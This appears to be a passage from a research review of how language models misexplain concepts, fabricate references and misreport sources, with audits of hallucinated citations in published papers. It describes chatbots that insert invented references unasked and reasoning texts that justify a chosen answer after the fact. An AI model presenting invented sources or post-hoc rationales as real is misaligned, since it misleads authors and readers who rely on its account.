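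*Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 2,194 well-being concepts, including psychological, medical and social ones. Each model explained every concept once for the general public and once for experts. Two other models rated the 43,880 explanations from 1 to 5, judging accuracy against definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.72 for accuracy when writing for the public and 3.41 when writing for experts, and o4-mini scored 4.73 and 3.72. The paper concludes that models are more likely to hallucinate when they write for experts.

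This may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. An explanation for experts should include distinctions, disputes and technical conditions that a dictionary leaves out, and a judge that treats the dictionary entry as the ideal answer may mark it down for them. The model judges also agreed less with human raters on the expert explanations. Dictionary and encyclopedia definitions are among the most widely copied texts on any concept, and a model that repeated them would score very well even if they were out of date. The measure therefore cannot separate common text from verified knowledge. Specialists can instead mark errors directly, as they did for the engineering answers that Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected.

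Readers can also easily overlook errors in fluent text. In a 2024 study, Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. That figure is out of date, but the study also found that users sometimes preferred the incorrect answers because they were well written, which may hold up better. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for this second finding.

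### Correct definitions and failed applications

A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding if a model can produce it from memory. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested how often models define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when asked.

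Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will keep making the same mistake, so a few questions are enough to reveal it. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as a valid use (1) or an invalid one (0), and call the correct interpretation f*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no person could answer correctly without the correct interpretation. A model has Potemkin understanding if its interpretation f agrees with f* on every question in the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do.

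In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. These definitions served as the keystone, and 94.2% of them were correct. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. Economics students, hired behavioural scientists and the researchers themselves supplied most of the labels.

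The published "Potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that random guessing would give a rate of 1. The next table shows the classification rates converted back to ordinary error rates.

| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, ordinary error rate | Generation | Editing |
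|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling the error rates makes the numbers look worse. This is fair for classification, where a rate of 0.55 suggests that the models failed on most questions, although they answered 72% correctly. But the post also halves the rates for generation and editing, which, according to the paper, were not doubled, so its figure of 20% for each is too low.

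The post's better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may be a poor sign of understanding in people too. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well as the definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. Neither shows how often people would fail the same tasks. Some labels are also open to dispute, particularly those for psychological biases, which experts assigned to 40 posts from a Reddit forum about overreacting. The study shows that these models defined concepts much better than they applied them, but it did not test its stronger claim that no human would show the same pattern.

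A second, automatic procedure asked models to write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade their own answers. In one case, a Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer as wrong. The overall rate was 0.62, equivalent to an ordinary error rate of 31%. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model may also grade its own wrong answers as correct. It is a lower bound only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding of the concept, but some could be slips in arithmetic or reading.

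In another test, models produced an example of a concept and then judged whether it fit the concept. They contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in fewer than 2%, so the problem already varied a good deal between models in early 2025.

No one seems to have rerun the benchmark on current models, and the closest later studies measure related gaps. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on a game in which competing firms choose locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases and carried one out in 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the instructions. Neither model described a correct strategy very often, so their poor play only partly reflects a gap between explaining a strategy and carrying it out.

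*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored 0.93 to 0.96 on judging. Their listing scores were 0.26 and 0.08 lower on the simplest tasks, and both models still had a large gap on code. Letting the models reason first closed the gap where they could follow a rule step by step. This counts against the stronger view in *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) that language models fail to carry out procedures they can explain because of structural limits. Those limits may be real for answers given in one step, but they matter less if the model can work through the procedure before it answers.

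### Evidence that models go beyond common text

The comparison experiments also provide some of the best evidence that models learn more than frequencies. Most pairs of rivers or buildings are never compared on the web, so a model that ranks them correctly must combine separate facts. Chan and colleagues found that the two larger OLMo-2 models learned to compare countries by their true areas. The 32-billion-parameter model began to do so after about 400 billion tokens of training, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters did not during the main stage of pretraining.

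Larger models also used their learned knowledge more selectively. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, the 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their own numbers when these were accurate and far apart, and to rely on cues such as popularity when they were not. The smallest models showed little sign of this. Two mid-sized models had more accurate numbers than some much larger ones but made worse comparisons. Size therefore seems to improve how models use facts as well as how many they store. This conflicts with the finding that larger models overshadow more, perhaps because training on random tokens gives a model no meaning to reason from.

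Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points in the Qwen3 models that Lehmann and colleagues tested, but the models' comparisons still did not always match their own numbers. In many of the reasoning texts the researchers inspected, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. A written chain of reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the conclusion rests on the facts cited.

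Models can also give some sources more weight than others, as they did with the marked documents in Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiment. In principle, a model could learn to give textbooks more weight than forum posts in the same way, which would let a correct minority of documents outweigh a mistaken majority. However, the experiment used useful and worthless text, and did not test sources that contradicted each other.

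### Which errors low coverage accounts for

Low coverage best explains wrong details, such as an incorrect date or default setting in an explanation of an obscure tool. It partly explains overshadowing, because a rare concept is more likely to have a similar concept that is much more common. But overshadowing depends on the imbalance between the two concepts, and adding text on both in their existing proportion would not change that imbalance.

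Popular misconceptions occur on topics with plenty of text, some of it wrong. More text helps only if it raises the proportion of corrections to false statements, or if the model learns which sources are reliable. The same is true of facts that changed before the training data ended, because older text still gives the outdated version.

Failures to use a stored fact need a different explanation. The models that ranked rivers wrongly had often learned the lengths, and GPT-4 gave faulty feedback even with the solution in its prompt. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examined the role of popularity when a model gave a wrong answer about a fact it could recall if asked another way. In 200 such errors, the type of error had no significant correlation with how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages. Less popular facts were only weakly associated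 with more failures of this kind. The model was an early one and page views are a rough measure of coverage, but the result fits the other evidence that models can still give wrong explanations of well-covered topics.

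## References to works that do not exist

Anyone with a search engine can usually check whether a cited work exists, whereas judging an explanation of a technical concept often takes a specialist. Fabricated references are therefore among the best-measured hallucinations. Researchers have counted them in model output and across millions of papers.

### How a model produces one

A reference has fixed fields: authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference) and often a DOI, an identifier that links to the work online. A model that has not stored a suitable work can still fill each field with a likely value. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine an AI-generated reference to an article on single-session interventions for mental health. The three authors are real and have published together, and the first has studied such interventions. The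 journal, *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, is real, the volume fits the year, and the DOI starts like the journal's other DOIs. But the article doesn't exist, so the DOI leads nowhere.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of each field in a reference separately. They had nine open models produce 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics without search. The author list was the least accurate field for every model. When asked for 15 references at a time, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 13% of author lists, 39% of venues, 40% of titles and 41% of years right. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply, probably because models list the works they recall best first. The team also trained classifiers to detect errors from the model's internal state. A classifier trained on one field was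 close to useless on the others, which suggests that each field has its own kind of error.

Some fabricated references are distorted versions of a real work. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls these "chimeric" and gives the example of a reference to a paper on a method called Self-Refine. The reference had the correct identifier on arXiv, an archive of papers posted before peer review (preprints), but an invented author list and extra words in the title. Invented authors tend to have common names, such as "Smith, George" and "Huang, Lisa". Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on nonexistent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

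A chatbot can add a fabricated reference to a text even when the author hasn't asked it for references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked all the references. He still missed a fabricated one that the chatbot had added, and a journal editor queried it.

### Rates in current models

Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the works ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) cited in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to newer models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references, though some other models still did. Based on the trend across models released between July 2024 and September 2026, Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remains. If they measured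 the effect as the share of fake references, that would be 11% or less.

Invented software package names and hallucinations in niche domains had also become less common, but still occurred. This is consistent with the fitted curve for recalled references, in which quality is lowest on topics with few published works. Fabrication can therefore be much more common on rare topics even when the average rate is low.

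The large audits of published papers cover periods ending in August 2025 and February 2026, so they mostly reflect older models. Their results also depend on how many authors use models and how carefully those authors check the output.

### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories. They looked only for titles that do not exist, in these steps:

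1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in OpenAlex and a similar catalogue, Semantic Scholar. This left 4.9% of references unmatched.
2. A small language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
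4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work or several papers citing the same title.

Many of the references still unmatched after this were real works that the databases lacked or that the software had misread. Such failures also occurred before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, at a fairly steady rate. The team therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and, with a regression, estimated:

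share of hallucinated references ≈ unmatched share − unmatched share before language models

The method gives a total but cannot show which of the unmatched references are fabricated. The next table has the estimates for August 2025.

| Repository | Main content | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
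| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science and law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

These add up to 12,738 references in August. The team estimates 146,932 for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. This estimate is less precise than it looks because it includes four months of extrapolation, and almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked only a 10% sample.

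The estimate could be too low, because the method misses real titles with invented authors and fabricated titles that several papers have copied. It could be too high if ordinary errors also became more common after 2022. Language models are still the most likely main cause, because estimated rates were higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (r = 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

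Most of the growth came from papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Many authors seem to have accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one. Senior authors on affected papers had published between 27% and 73% less before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, depending on the repository.

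Real researchers whose names appeared as authors in hallucinated references had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Training text mentions prominent researchers more often, which would make a model more likely to generate their names. The real references in papers containing hallucinated references were also skewed towards prominent researchers, so models may influence who gets credit through real references as well as invented ones.

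Neither moderation nor peer review removes most of these references. Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that the rate of hallucinated references reached 2.2%. They estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references in all submissions still got past moderation. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, they checked the published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and reviewers rarely have time to look up every entry.

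### Audits that confirm individual cases

Topaz and colleagues published another large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026) describe the method in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Software looked up the DOI or PubMed number in each reference and compared the work it belongs to with the details in the reference. If they did not match, the software searched four databases for the cited title. A language model then screened the remaining cases, and people validated the results.

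Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that a team classified 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was 57% higher for review articles than for other papers. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

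Topaz says the system is 91% accurate. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the published letter leaves out considerable detail about the methods. Without that detail, outsiders can't easily judge how many fabricated references the system missed.

For their analysis in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks. They took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and the company's software ranked these publications by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, the references in 22 were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear.

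Sixty-five out of 4,000 is 1.6%. If the same share applied to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. This is a rough estimate. Nobody checked a few hundred other publications that the software had marked as risky, so the true number in the sample is probably higher. The sample also left out smaller publishers, which have fewer resources for checking references.

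### Why the audits disagree

Both large audits cover PubMed Central, but their rates of fabricated references differ widely. The audit published in *The Lancet* found 4,046, or 0.004% of the references checked (about one in 24,000). Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% (one in 370), which is 65 times the rate in *The Lancet* audit.

The two estimates cover different periods, which explains part of the gap. The *Lancet* figure averages three years, and fabricated references were rare in the first, whereas the other estimate is for August 2025. In early 2026, Topaz's team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.015% of references, which is still about an eighteenth of the other estimate.

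Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what each team counted. Topaz's team excluded the 23% of references that had no DOI or PubMed number. An invented work has no number of its own, so the team could count it only if its reference carried a number belonging to something else. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that the most blatant fakes are probably among the excluded references. Topaz's team also had to establish that each reference was fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the baseline, including any real works whose titles a model had changed beyond recognition. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as an estimate of the total that depends on the baseline.

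Rates per paper are also easy to confuse with rates per reference. The *Nature* figure of 1.6% and the *Lancet* figure of one in 458 (0.2%) are shares of papers, and a paper with 40 references has 40 chances to include a fake one.

### Machine learning and language processing conferences

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 0.28% (20 papers) in 2024 to 2.59% (275 papers) in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, it was 3.7%. These figures are minimums, because they mainly checked references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences.

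According to the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), an independent analysis found references to nonexistent works in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, so 53 would be about 1%. A later audit by Russinovich and colleagues, cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), found a much higher rate, with at least two probably fabricated references in about 5% of 2025 papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security. The rates probably differ so much because the checkers and their thresholds differed.

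The programme chairs of ACL 2026 found references to nonexistent works in over 100 papers that had passed peer review. An automated system flagged the references, and senior committee members confirmed that the works did not exist. The chairs then rejected the papers.

### How automatic checks work and where they fail

A reference checker splits each reference into fields, searches databases for the work and compares what it finds. Sakai and colleagues, for example, calculated the similarity of two titles as

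similarity = 1 − d ÷ length of the longer title

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other. They flagged a reference if no title in the databases reached 0.9. This produced 4,104 flags in 2,950 papers, and a manual check confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of those papers, or 10%. The number of flags was a useful guide. Only 5% of papers with one flag had a fabricated reference, compared with 61% of papers with four and all ten papers with nine or more. But papers with one or two flags still made up two thirds of the confirmed cases, so checking only the most suspicious papers would miss most of the problem.

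Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had established by hand that 33 of the references were fabricated or had other problems, such as a wrong DOI.

| Checker | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

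HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the good ones, so its flags did not distinguish the two. It was designed for papers in ACL's format, which may explain the result. RefChecker missed only one problem reference but also flagged half of the good ones.

False alarms matter even more when fabricated references are rare. Suppose that 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated. A checker that finds all 14 but also flags half of the genuine references raises about 5,000 false alarms, more than 350 for each fabricated reference. The three test documents may have been unusually difficult, since the large audits flagged a far smaller share of references. The company GPTZero screened submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, and flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 references for a manual check.

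Many real references are flagged as nonexistent because software misreads the PDF. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to an existing work. He withdrew this result in November. His software had run DOIs together with the text that followed them and mistaken pieces of tables for references. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 references it had classified as "phantoms" was fabricated.

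İlter then read the references from the papers' source files and checked doubtful cases by hand. He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers. This is below the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv as a whole, but the sample is small, and one more paper like those two would change the rate considerably. His correction doesn't undermine their estimate, because extraction errors that were equally common before 2023 cancel out when they subtract the earlier rate.

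Chimeric references are hard to catch with any single check. Eight of the 13 fabrications were first counted as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. Two others gave the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted, so looking it up would have seemed to confirm the reference. A real thesis or workshop paper that no database lists can also look just like a fabrication. A useful checker therefore has to report "not found" separately from "could not check", and someone has to read the doubtful entries.

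Fabricated references can also make the databases used to detect them less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in reference lists and match no real publication.

### Penalties and corrections

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Hallucinated references count as such evidence, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only if another venue has accepted them first. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv has since also capped how many papers one person can submit.

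Conferences can be stricter. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects the papers without review. EMNLP uses GPTZero to check every reference in submissions, and senior committee members then examine the ones it flags. A single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and make all the authors ineligible for EMNLP 2026 and 2027. This penalty is severe, given that some real but poorly indexed works might also be unverifiable. Sakai and colleagues advise against automatic penalties because authors may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model themselves.

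Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions don't depend on those references. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

At the time of the audit by Topaz's team, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. In a commentary on the audit, two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz prefers a correction if one or two such references are incidental to the findings. His position seems more proportionate for most research papers, because a fabricated reference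 shows that the authors did not read the work they cite, but not that their own data are wrong. The case for retraction is stronger for literature reviews, where the references are the evidence.

Leaving the references uncorrected is also harmful, because other authors can copy them and developers train models on open-access papers. Each copy then adds to the training data coverage of a work that does not exist.

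## Real sources misreported and relevant work left out

A reference checker can confirm that a cited work exists, but the work may not support the sentence that cites it. Misreported sources are harder to find than fabricated references because someone has to read the cited work. A text can also mislead by leaving out relevant work, even if it reports every source correctly.

### Nine kinds of wrong citation

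In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,453 citations into correct ones (504) and nine kinds of error. Their dataset, VeriCite, pairs each citing sentence with the passage it cites. The table illustrates the categories with an invented passage: "In adults over 65 with insomnia, eight weeks of evening exercise reduced sleep latency by 12 minutes." (Sleep latency is the time it takes to fall asleep.) The last column gives the range of F1 scores for eight models that reasoned before answering. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's labels of one kind that were right, and recall, the share of citations of that kind that the model found.

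| Category | Citing sentence | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | Evening exercise reduced sleep latency by 21 minutes | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | Evening exercise increased sleep latency | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | Evening meditation reduced sleep latency | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | Evening exercise reduced slumber dormancy | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Over-generalization | Exercise reduces sleep latency | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
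| Over-specific | Evening exercise reduced sleep latency in women over 80 | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | Evening exercise reduced sleep latency and improved memory | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| No evidence | Evening exercise lowers blood pressure | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Other | Any error that fits none of these | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

Readers can see wrong numbers, reversed findings, wrong names and odd phrases on the surface, but they need some understanding of the passage to recognize the other four named categories. Published papers contain examples of all eight. In one case, researchers counted how many focus groups other studies used but didn't recommend a number. They later found that 50.7% of 205 articles citing their work had treated such descriptive figures as recommendations.

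Whether an error is in the surface wording or the meaning is a poor guide to how hard it is for models to detect. "No evidence" was the easiest category, perhaps because many of the cited passages are about a different subject. Models did badly on wrong names and tortured phrases because they tended to correct them silently before judging the citation. One model noticed "device learning" where the source had "machine learning", called it a minor typo and marked the citation as correct. Another calculated that a dataset had 278 more annotations than an older one, then accepted "300 more" as a reasonable approximation, as many human readers would.

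The labels involve judgement. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.763 on 15 citations from one part of the dataset and 0.634 on 49 from the other. A machine-learning expert confirmed 83% of the labels they agreed on in the smaller sample and all of those in the larger one.

The team also merged the nine error labels into one to measure how well models separate correct citations from incorrect ones, and reports average F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97. These scores cannot be right if the per-category scores are. Merging the error labels doesn't change which citations a model called correct, so the F1 for correct citations should stay at 0.78 to 0.86. Even with a perfect F1 for incorrect citations, the average could not exceed 0.93. For all eight models, the reported average is higher than the model's per-category scores allow.

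Annotators created most of the errors in VeriCite by deliberately altering correct citations, much as other researchers plant errors in papers to test AI reviewers. VeriCite therefore doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs in real writing. It also makes the task easier by supplying the relevant passage, which a reader would normally have to find in the full paper.

### How often people misquote their sources

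Medical researchers have measured quotation errors in published papers since the 1980s. They call an error major if the source does not support the claim at all, and minor if a detail is wrong. In one minor error, a paper referred to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, including 11.9% with major errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, added 18 studies and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% with major errors. The estimate fell because they counted differently, and they found no change in error rates over the whole period.

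Many studies report how many references they checked, but not how often the papers quoted each one. Suppose a study finds 25 errors in 100 references, a rate of 25%. If papers quote each reference 1.56 times on average, as they did in the studies that counted quotations, then the 100 references produce 156 quotations and the error rate falls to 16%. The new analysis makes this adjustment for 22 of its 46 studies. Applying the adjustment to the original 28 studies gives 17.0%. The adjustment assumes that the extra quotations contain no errors, so the new estimate may be too low. The 24 studies that needed no adjustment averaged 21.5%.

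Results also vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. A rate of about one in six is still a useful baseline for judging models. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) cite work by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. That is nearly four times the human rate of major errors. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the human and model studies cover different fields and use different criteria.

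### Summaries that say more than the study

Models also broaden findings when they summarise a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading journals. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

- It describes a whole category instead of the people studied. For example, an effect on "participants' climate change beliefs" became an effect on "individuals' beliefs".
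- It is in the present tense. Coffee that "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them.
- It recommends an action. Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" became advice that the diet "should be considered".

The next table shows what percentage of 100 medical abstracts and of the newer models' summaries of them had a generalised conclusion.

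| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while ChatGPT-4.5 did. This distinction means little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose result (40%, p = 0.064) is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's (41%, p = 0.047). They are classified differently only because they fall on either side of the significance threshold.

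For a human comparison, the study used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely", but reading an odds ratio that way overstates the difference when an outcome is common. If 20% of the experts' summaries generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 55% for the models, which is less than three times the experts' rate.

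The measure also depends heavily on tense. In all eight test conditions for the four older models, the number of summaries counted as broader than the abstract equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This is because, by definition, a statement about a whole category must be in the present tense to count. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that the past tense limits a result to the sample, but many readers would see no difference between "did not increase" and "does not increase". Other changes clearly matter, such as when an abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people at two particular doses, and Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

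No one seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. In a follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred statements without qualifiers for scientific reporting, whereas people disliked them. Models may therefore broaden findings because they treat broad statements as more credible than people do. However, the paper notes that some ratings may reflect how broad a sentence sounds rather than whether the rater believes the finding generalises.

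A later study, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, compared summaries of one document on knee rehabilitation. According to its limitations section, it included too few summaries for the lack of a significant difference to show that models and experts are equally good.

Reading only the abstract may also lead a model to overstate a paper's findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model rated the main results of papers in some fields as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where authors hedge more. A model that cannot get past a paywall often has only the abstract. The test used one model and a small set of journals.

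### Which works models choose to cite

Writing a background section also involves choosing what to cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with people by hiding each citing sentence in 1,746 papers from three language processing conferences in 2025. They gave six models the surrounding sentences and asked them to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. Another model then labelled every sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

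People wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time and models 11% to 17%. When the original sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases and was supporting in 13% to 31%. Supporting sentences became contrasting in only 4% to 8% of cases. Some criticism may have disappeared because the neighbouring sentences did not show that the writer disagreed with anyone. The shift was essentially unchanged when GPT-5.1 could search the web. A background section written this way would make researchers in a field appear to agree more than they do.

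For the same type of citation, models also generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people chose, although two models chose less-cited papers for contrasting citations. Models recall highly cited papers more easily, and they favour prominent authors even in references they fabricate.

Studies disagree on whether models favour older or newer work. When writing contrasting sentences, the models in this experiment cited work that was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work people cited. The difference remained when the team considered only papers old enough that they could have been in the models' training data. But *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models favoured more recent works, as well as highly cited works, short titles and prestigious venues.

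Human citations are biased too. In the same conference papers, 7% to 10% of them went to work by the papers' authors or their direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. Models may therefore point a writer to work from outside the writer's own circle, if that work is already well known.

Free access probably affects which papers a model cites, even when it cites from memory. Between 77% and 92% of the real references in Naser's audit were open access, depending on the model, while *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) puts the share for biomedical research at 50% to 55%. The comparison is rough because biomedicine was only one of Naser's four fields.

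### What a literature section leaves out

Counting omissions requires a list of everything a review should have considered. Al Kalbani and colleagues had such a list for the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, because some of them had already published a review based on 102 articles from a systematic search. They asked five AI tools to find those articles. The best tool found 42, and the five together found 57.

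Much of this was a problem of access. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, the coding agent Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) notes that relying on papers available online also tends to exclude books, book chapters and older work, and that researchers get no warning of the gap. The selection can also change between runs, as it did in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), which tested a tool that writes reports with 20 to 40 references.

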